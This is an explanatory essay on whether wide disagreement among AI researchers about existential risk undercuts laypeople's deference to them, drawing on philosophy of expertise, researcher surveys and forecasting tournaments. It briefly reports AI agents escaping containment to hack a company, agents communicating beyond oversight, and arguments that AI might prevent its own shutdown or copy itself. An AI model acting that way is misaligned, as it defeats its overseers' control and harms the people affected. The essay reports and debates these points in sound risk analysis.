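# Does deep disagreement among AI experts undermine the case for deferring to them?

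## What deferring to AI experts means, and the argument against it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely the systems they build are to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss. Their estimates range from near zero to near certainty. Few people outside the field can check the technical arguments, so public debate relies heavily on what experts believe. Philosophers have studied when a person should trust experts and how disagreement among those experts should affect that trust.

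The best-known appeal to expertise in this debate is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories call for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no argument or probability. Its force comes from who signed it, beginning with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind the neural networks that today's AI uses. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presents the signatories as a "historic coalition of AI experts" and lists them by credential, including the researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook and the two most cited computer scientists. It also mentions that the leaders of Meta had not signed.

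Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. In an undated profile, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he calls existential fears about AI "preposterous". He is still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. At an event in Seoul covered by the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that present systems are not clever enough to control people, and that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

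Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction from AI within the next few decades, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. But Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, gives the same range as Hinton's estimate of societal collapse, a different and less final event, and adds that Hinton calls such numbers a "wild guess". In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because his research now pointed to a technical solution. In October 2026, he still joined Hinton and about 400 other scientists in an open letter calling for a global organisation to set rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities.

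Some people at both ends of the debate reject the appeal to expertise altogether. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton's estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, discuss the split among scientists in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite the worried scientists but advise readers to evaluate the arguments and treat the question of why experts disagree as an afterthought.

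### Full and partial deference

Deferring to someone means giving weight to their judgement because of who they are, rather than because one has checked their reasons. A reader defers to Hinton if they worry about AI because he does, but not if they worry because they have worked through his arguments and found them sound. Most people probably do some of each.

Deference comes in grades. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, contrasts the people we should follow entirely with advisers whose opinions should guide us "in a less than fully authoritative way". The philosopher's example of the first kind is a local weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60%, his is 60% too, and the same holds for every other claim about the weather. In symbols, let P be the layperson's probabilities and P′ the adviser's. The layperson treats the adviser as an expert, in Elga's technical sense,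 if for any claim H and any P′ the adviser might have:

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

This is full deference, which involves trusting both the adviser's information and her judgement, the way she gets from information to opinion. Elga separates the two with an example in which he has secretly been seeding the clouds. The forecaster doesn't know this and gives rain a 5% chance. He shouldn't copy her 5%, but he can still adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. If X is his extra information, the right-hand side becomes P′(H | X). Elga calls an adviser followed in this way a guru.

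A drunk forecaster, by contrast, has all the meteorological data but responds to it badly, so the layperson has to discount her judgement. This case is closer to the AI debate, since few laypeople know anything relevant that Hinton or LeCun has missed. When LeCun says that "paranoia" leads some people in AI labs to poor decisions, as Forlini reports, he is attacking their judgement rather than their information.

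Elga thinks full deference is almost never reasonable. If the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude she had gone mad, so his trust in her had limits all along. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust from someone who might be wrong about which advisers are good. In practice, this leaves partial deference, which treats the adviser's view as one piece of evidence among others.

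Partial deference is easiest to picture as a weighted average, though Elga's definitions don't require averaging. Suppose a reader's hunch is that the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Giving Hinton's estimate (say 15%) equal weight raises the reader's estimate to 8%. Adding LeCun at zero, again with equal weight, lowers it to a little over 5%. Hinton may be doing something similar. Yudkowsky and Soares report that his "independent personal assessment" is above 50%, far higher than the 10% to 20% he usually gives. The two figures are consistent if the lower one already takes into account colleagues who see less danger.

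The weights in that example were arbitrary. Elga separates two questions: how far to defer to a given adviser, and how to use her opinion once that is settled. He offers an answer only to the second, and calls the first "huge, difficult, and domain-specific". For AI risk, nearly all the difficulty is in deciding how far to defer to each expert.

### The layperson between rival experts

The main reason to defer to AI experts is that the alternative is worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists factors that affect how likely someone is to answer a question correctly, including evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias. At least for questions about how AI works, an AI researcher almost always has more of the first three than a layperson. It's less clear that researchers are less biased, since their careers and companies can depend on the answer. A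 layperson who declines to defer still relies on a guess, their own, which is based on less evidence and knowledge.

Trust of this kind need not be blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a stranger in the street who asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition. The listener understands it but has never thought about whether it is true. The listener has far more reason to believe it if the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor than if the stranger is a nine-year-old. So facts about a speaker can give a listener good reason to believe a claim the listener cannot assess. The 2023 press release, with its list of credentials, relies on this.

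When two experts contradict each other, a hearer cannot believe both. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a bare assertion gives a hearer some initial reason to accept it, whoever the speaker is. Goldman points out that this principle doesn't help the hearer choose between rival experts, because it gives an initial reason to believe each of them. Scientists can choose by testing a colleague's claims against their own opinions on the subject. But a novice, as Goldman uses the word, either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them this way. Limits of time, money or ability also prevent the novice from becoming an expert before having to decide.

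Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. There is no obvious equivalent check for someone who predicts, or rules out, an event that has never happened.

Goldman distinguishes being an expert from being widely believed to be one. By his definition, an expert has a substantial body of true beliefs about the subject, more than the vast majority of people have, and can work out true answers to new questions. Textbooks, prizes and citations are marks of reputation, and they are good evidence that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun know a great deal about neural networks. Whether any of the three has true beliefs about the chance of extinction is a separate question.

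Two groups may be worth listening to about that chance. Domain experts have specialist knowledge of the subject, such as AI research or the study of AI risk. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually without specialist knowledge of the subject.

### Deep disagreement

Many expert disputes end when more facts come in. If two engineers disagree about whether a model can break out of a particular test environment, they can run the model and see. A layperson watching the dispute can wait for the result.

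The philosopher Robert Fogelin named a different kind of dispute in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). He held that argument works only when the two sides share enough background beliefs and enough agreed ways of settling a question. In a deep disagreement they don't, because they differ over the principles by which each decides what counts as a reason. His examples were abortion and affirmative action. On his account, a bitter or stubborn quarrel isn't necessarily deep, because it may be about something that ordinary evidence could settle. He concluded that rational argument cannot resolve deep disagreements. One can use the term without accepting that conclusion, to mean a disagreement about what counts as good evidence or argument, which more facts alone may not settle.

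In parts of the AI dispute, experts agree about what happened but disagree about what it shows. In July 2026, for example, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their limits and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed leaky, badly designed containment. Hinton told the Guardian, in remarks Constantin quotes, that only a few years ago people dismissed the idea of rogue agents learning to communicate with one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". LeCun sees an engineering failure that better engineers would have prevented, while Hinton sees an early instance of what he has been warning about. Ten more such incidents would probably not change either man's mind, because they disagree about what these incidents show about future, more capable systems.

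Huang and Hinton disagree about what evidence a probability estimate needs. Huang complains that the 10% is "not grounded on science". Hinton largely agrees that nobody can calculate it, but thinks an informed guess about a serious danger is still worth having. They couldn't resolve this with more data on AI systems, because they disagree about whether an uncalculated probability deserves any weight.

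Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, provides some evidence that views on AI risk cluster together. The survey of 111 AI experts found two sets of correlated beliefs. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and believes that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and believes that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control without anyone putting them there. We would expect a deep disagreement to produce clusters like these, but they don't prove that one exists. Field also found that the "tool" group knew less of the research on AI safety, so some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity, which reading could fix. Whether self-preservation drives emerge can also be tested, at least partly,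 by experiment.

In an ordinary dispute, the facts will eventually show a layperson which experts to trust. But when the dispute is deep, the experts don't agree on any test that either side could fail, so the layperson seems to have to choose a standard of evidence before choosing an expert.

### The argument from disagreement

The case against deferring to AI experts about catastrophe can now go into numbered steps.

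1. A layperson is justified in deferring to experts on a question only if those experts are reliable on that question.
2. Wide disagreement among experts shows that they are not reliable on the question, or that a layperson cannot tell which of them are.
3. AI experts disagree widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe.
4. So a layperson is not justified in deferring to AI experts on that chance.

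Premise 1 depends on what "reliable" means. If it means "better than the layperson", experts could be rather poor forecasters and still qualify. It could instead mean meeting a fixed standard of accuracy, however badly everyone else does. The argument needs something like the fixed standard, but then its defender has to explain why an adviser who falls short deserves no weight at all rather than a little. The premise also requires experts to be reliable "on that question". The trade publication Capacity quotes LeCun telling people to listen to economists about AI's effect on jobs, not to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei or to "Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me". If knowing how to build neural networks doesn't make someone reliable about the labour market, it may not make them reliable about extinction either.

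The first half of premise 2 starts from the idea that if two people look at the same evidence and one says 0% while the other says 99%, at most one of them has read it correctly. So in a group with a wide spread (individual estimates that lie far from each other), an expert picked at random is likely to be quite wrong. This shows that experts are unreliable as a body only if an aggregate, meaning one figure computed from many people's estimates, such as a median or a mean, is no more accurate than the individual estimates.

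Yudkowsky and Soares give another argument for the same half of the premise. They think practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war risked global catastrophe, whereas the three Turing Award winners split two to one on AI. They take this disagreement as a sign that the field is immature, but it doesn't reassure them. AI companies build stronger systems every year without understanding how they work, while physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb. On this view, the experts could be unreliable and the danger could still be real.

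The second half of premise 2 requires that a novice has no usable way to pick the better expert. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence a novice might use, and all of them would have to fail in the case of AI. The argument also has a small logical gap, because premise 1 as worded mentions only whether the experts are reliable. To connect with the second half of premise 2, it has to mean that the layperson must have some way of identifying the reliable ones.

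Premise 3 is harder to establish than it sounds. In the broad sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, any difference in confidence counts as disagreement, so people at 10% and 12% disagree. For experts to disagree "widely", the gap must be big enough to change what a layperson should conclude. The experts must also be answering the same question. Somebody who gives 15% for societal collapse and somebody who gives 1% for extinction may not disagree. The views of three famous prizewinners, or even LeCun's zero and the 99% that Field cites from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, show only how far apart the extremes are. Surveys are needed to find out where everyone else stands.

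The conclusion has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading rules out only full deference, which was hardly possible anyway, since nobody can adopt both Hinton's estimate and LeCun's. The strong reading, which is the one that would change how people argue about AI, also rules out partial deference. It would mean that a layperson should give the experts' estimates no weight.

On either reading, the conclusion is about what to believe, and deciding what to do works differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor whose colleagues cannot say whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but she can't avoid a decision about treatment, because continuing to deliberate is already a choice against surgery. Hinton's answer to Huang was also about action. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10%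 chance of crashing.

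## How widely AI researchers disagree about catastrophe

To test premise 3, we need to know where other AI researchers fall between LeCun's zero and Yampolskiy's 99%. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first.

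### The surveys and their results

The 2016 survey covered authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022, the team invited a random half of the researchers who had published there the year before, and 738 people took part. In 2023, it invited every author it could reach from six leading venues (NeurIPS, ICML, three other conferences and a journal) and offered each $50. The response rate was 15%, with 2,778 people taking part. The NeurIPS and ICML authors among them gave similar answers to the other respondents, so the wider sample probably doesn't distort comparisons between the years.

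The main question about catastrophe asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "will at some point exist". HLMI means unaided machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: "extremely good", mildly good, neutral, mildly bad and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

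In all three surveys, the median researcher gave the worst outcome a 5% chance, but answers varied widely. In 2022, 25% of respondents gave it no chance and 48% gave it at least 10%, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* The share giving it at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

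In 2023, the share of respondents giving the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. At most 36% gave it no chance, because 64% gave some weight to both the best and the worst outcomes. About one in ten put the worst outcome at 25% or more. So Yampolskiy's 99% is far from typical. LeCun's zero isn't typical either, but many more respondents gave estimates near it.

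Researchers may not have become less worried between 2022 and 2023, despite the lower mean. The team also gave each respondent one of several questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two versions appeared in both years, and their means barely moved (from 15.7% to 16.2%, and from 20.5% to 19.4%), though only about 150 people had answered each one in 2022. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means for every version, and Grace and colleagues add the shares at 10% or more:

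| Outcome in the 2023 question | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, if HLMI exists | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of a 2024 survey. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that researchers' forecasts for advanced AI have moved earlier again.

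### Four sources of spread

Premise 3 is about disagreement between people. But two people's estimates can also differ because they have different outcomes in mind, because the question's wording swayed them in different directions, or because each is unsure and has to pick a number.

The survey's extinction questions also cover permanent disempowerment, because the team wanted to include anything that would effectively end humanity's future. In 2023, AI Impacts guessed that many "extremely bad" answers referred to disasters on the scale of extinction, because the more direct questions had similar medians. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, is more cautious in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, because some respondents wrote in other dangers and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about those than about extinction. News reports of a "5% chance of extinction" therefore probably overstate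 what many respondents meant.

The table also appears to show a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. Yet the median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the team assigned people to the questions at random, and the same thing happened in 2022, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Perhaps a specific route to disaster is easier to imagine.

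Framing affected answers more when the question was about timing. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI by fixed dates, such as 20 years away. Grace and colleagues found that answers to the first version implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while answers to the second implied 34 years.

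Another version of the timing question asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, and all occupations only by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but it may be because respondents had been thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, just before the question about all occupations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, trusts the 2047 answer more and treats 2116 as mostly meaningless. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the survey's two sets of answers, takes medians rather than means, and gets 2073.

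The most extreme framing effect on record involved laypeople. Karger and colleagues, who ran a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, asked college graduates for extinction probabilities in different ways. One group first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might affect AI researchers, although mathematical training may partly protect them.

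These results make it hard to trust any single headline number. But framing effects can't explain why people who answered the same question in the same format gave such different answers.

Some of that remaining spread reflects uncertainty within each person. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A researcher who says 10% still expects humanity to avoid catastrophe, and may differ only slightly in outlook from a colleague who says 3%. Averages hide this uncertainty, since an average of 50% could come from a group in which everyone is unsure or from one in which half the members are certain of disaster and half are certain of safety.

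The individual forecasts Adamczewski examines show that experts disagree about timing and aren't just unsure. For full automation by 2048, with tasks and occupations pooled, a quarter of experts gave less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave more than 60%. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers formed two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. The split on tasks was milder, but still large. Among respondents who gave a probability for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%.

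The researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When asked how much their views on when HLMI would arrive differed from those of the typical AI researcher, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

The spread on catastrophe is smaller in percentage points but still matters. The middle half of the 2023 answers about extinction or disempowerment from AI covered 19 points. Since the median was 5%, about a quarter of respondents gave roughly 20% or more, while another quarter gave less than 5%. Some of them surely had different outcomes in mind, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. So premise 3 is true, though the range is narrower than "near zero to near certainty" suggests, with most researchers somewhere between zero and 25%. Where the risk falls in that range should still change what a layperson concludes, because a 20% chance of ending humanity's future needs a great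 deal of attention and a zero chance needs none.

### Objections to the surveys

Several researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and objected to having to assume that HLMI will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were the most likely to reply. She also noted that the six venues didn't include the main conferences on AI ethics.

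Other critics pointed to the survey's funding. Its backers include Open Philanthropy, which is associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival.

Grace replies to most of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients couldn't have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, but 59% of those who did gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, almost the same share as among all respondents.

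Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Someone who has barely considered the subject is unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI.

This largely rebuts the claim that worried people inflated the median, but it doesn't show that sceptics were equally willing to take part. Dietterich, for example, didn't take part because of the questions. In a tiny informal poll after the 2024 survey, two of 12 people who hadn't responded cited concern about the effects of such research.

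The reply also makes it harder to justify deferring to these researchers. If people who have hardly thought about a risk give the same median as the whole group, the 5% may owe little to expertise. Only about 10% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. Grace and colleagues found a higher median, 9%, among those who had thought about it at least "a lot". Careful thought may raise the estimate, or people who were already worried may think about the subject more.

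Grace says that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. She doesn't claim that this makes funding irrelevant in general.

People with no practice in probability judgements may also write "5%" when they mean something far smaller, such as 0.01%. Grace answers that someone with such a tiny number in mind, who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would put 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant something minuscule. This is a reasonable defence against an error of several orders of magnitude, but a weaker one against the possibility that 5% is a conventional way to express "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

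Dietterich doubts that most respondents did any careful risk analysis, and Grace more or less agrees. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and doesn't think anyone should act on the exact figures. She thinks they are useful because they refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

### Where researchers agree

Researchers who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree about what to do. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016, and only 8% wanted it prioritized less. The survey defined this research broadly as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, such as making systems easier to interpret. Some of the 70% may therefore have been thinking of everyday harms. The most common worry was the spread of false information, which 86% called a substantial or extreme concern.

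More than half (54%) also thought the argument that advanced AI will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" points to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 5% said it wasn't a real problem. They were more divided on the pace of AI development. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic for humanity, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% chose the current speed.

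### Timing forecasts outside the surveys

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts from other sources and found that they also disagree about timing. In 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was that advanced AI would arrive in 2039. By 2025, the median had moved to 2031. Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters, had a median of 2043. Forecasts calculated from explicit models had medians ranging from 2052 to later than the year 3000.

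Differing definitions account for some of that range. Some forecasts are about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. Others are about transformative AI, which could change the whole economy without being general. HLMI is a stricter standard than either because it requires AI to do every task more cheaply than people can. The Metaculus median also moved eight years closer in about two years, so researchers may now give different dates than they did in 2023.

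## Whose expertise should count

AI Impacts surveyed people who build AI systems, but good forecasters with no technical background might judge the chance of a catastrophe better. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought both groups together and paid them to try to change each other's minds.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, swaps the totals for superforecasters and experts. The results table lists 88 superforecasters, so there can't have been only 80.

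Participants first made their forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before mixed teams debated and forecast again. For questions with answers due by 2030, the organisers promised prizes for accuracy. Later dates, such as 2100, were too far off for this, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

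Hadshar gives these median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups differed more about AI than about any other threat, and four months of discussion hardly changed that. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, as people tend to do when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. Some participants blamed the format instead. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one doubted that written comment threads were adequate for such complex topics, and another described teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous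 usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to decide which group to believe: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, other experts' appraisals of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. How much the number in agreement matters depends on whether the experts think independently, which is a separate problem. A layperson can use the other four kinds of evidence to assess the gap between these two groups.

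### Arguments

An argument can help a novice directly if the novice can check its premises and reasoning. Goldman thinks novices usually can't, because experts rely on "esoteric" statements, whose truth only a specialist can judge. But a novice can also watch a debate and infer that an expert who answers every objection, while the opponent leaves some unanswered, probably knows more about the subject. Goldman warns that a polished speaker can create the same impression.

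Laypeople can follow much of the argument about AI catastrophe, and specialist training doesn't settle that part of it. Hadshar lists the points that the tournament's teams wrote down. Sceptics argued that AI would have little reason to devote so many resources to killing millions of people in remote places, and that people wouldn't give it control of critical systems. Worried participants argued that people would be tempted to hand over that control for the sake of efficiency, and that an AI might act first to stop people from shutting it down.

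In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive debate, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI read, wrote and talked by video over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't attribute the change to the project's arguments.

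Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's case well. But one reader of the full report noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the point that group's own summary began with, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

Another commenter reasoned in the sceptics' favour that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade smart people with good predictive records. That is some evidence for the sceptics, but their own arguments also failed to bring the domain experts anywhere near 0.12%. A layperson trying to choose a side by seeing which one ran out of answers would have had little evidence to use.

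The project was more useful for showing where the two groups disagreed, which was over how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. Both groups were almost equally confident that by 2100 AI would outthink people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave fairly similar odds (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned) that AI would do severe harm within the next 1,000 years, meaning extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

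Participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their views on catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Another question that was highly informative for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

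Part of this disagreement is deep in the sense defined earlier, because the two groups differ about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. But the groups do share some tests, though neither expects the results available by 2030 to shift its views very far. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views, and the concerned group said that years without any would reassure them.

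### Credentials

Goldman treats a degree or a professional post as a kind of testimony from the people who award it that the holder has mastered the methods and basic facts of a field. For AI risk, it isn't obvious which field is relevant.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts, which found the "tool" and "agent" clusters, also tested how well respondents knew eight technical ideas. All of them knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms. But 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The same was true of 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people. A distinguished machine-learning researcher may therefore be close to a novice about the arguments for catastrophe.

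Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap is fairly weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. Field also had respondents read a short text, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and their views barely changed.

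Goldman's account of expertise gives another reason for caution. He separates the main questions in a field from questions about what evidence exists and what other researchers think of it. Someone can know the answers to the second kind of question and still be wrong about the first. An experienced astrologer, for example, knows far more astrology than an astronomer does, but is still wrong about whether it works. Familiarity with the vocabulary of AI safety shows that someone has studied the case for concern, but not that the case is sound.

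Relying only on specialists in AI safety also creates a selection problem, because few people who conclude that the risk is tiny make a career of reducing it. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. These people have thought about the subject far more than most AI researchers have, but their answers still ranged from 5% to 95%. Deferring only to this group would therefore raise the typical estimate without ending the disagreement.

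The tournament had a similar problem. According to the comments on its announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter added that joining a months-long contest about the end of the world was a much stranger thing for an expert to do than for a superforecaster. The experts who agreed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

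### Interests

Experts' conclusions sometimes clearly correlate with their interests. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If only one of two experts has a reason to distort the truth, a novice should trust the other more. This helps less when both have such reasons.

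Critics often say that AI company leaders exaggerate the danger to gain from the rules that follow. In November 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing for the leading AI companies in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

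Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic. Governments could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This doesn't fully answer Sacks, since a large company can profit from a rule that hurts its competitors more. A better answer is that the charge applies to very few of the people who are worried. Most people who publish machine-learning papers don't run companies that would benefit from a licence, and even those who had barely thought about the subject gave a median of 5% in the 2023 survey. Company leaders also have a motive to play down danger, because frightened customers and governments can reject their products. Huang, who dismisses Hinton's estimate, sells the chips that AI companies use. It seems reasonable to discount what both Amodei and Huang say about the risk and to rely on other sources.

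Academics and researchers at charities have interests too. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. A commenter on that project thought the two sides had very different amounts at stake, because members of the concerned group are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster could raise an estimate from 0.1% to 2% and lose almost nothing. On the other hand, many AI researchers have a reason to think AI development is safe, because their careers depend on it continuing. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole research community is harder for outsiders to detect than one person's financial interest, because the colleagues they might consult have the same bias.

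### Track records

Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Predicting an eclipse takes expertise, but anyone can check the prediction on the day. Someone who is repeatedly right must know something that most people don't. This test is useless for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to check them. The best substitute is accuracy on questions that are resolved sooner.

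By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This supports giving superforecasters and experts more weight than a layperson's own hunch. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports that individual participants didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend.

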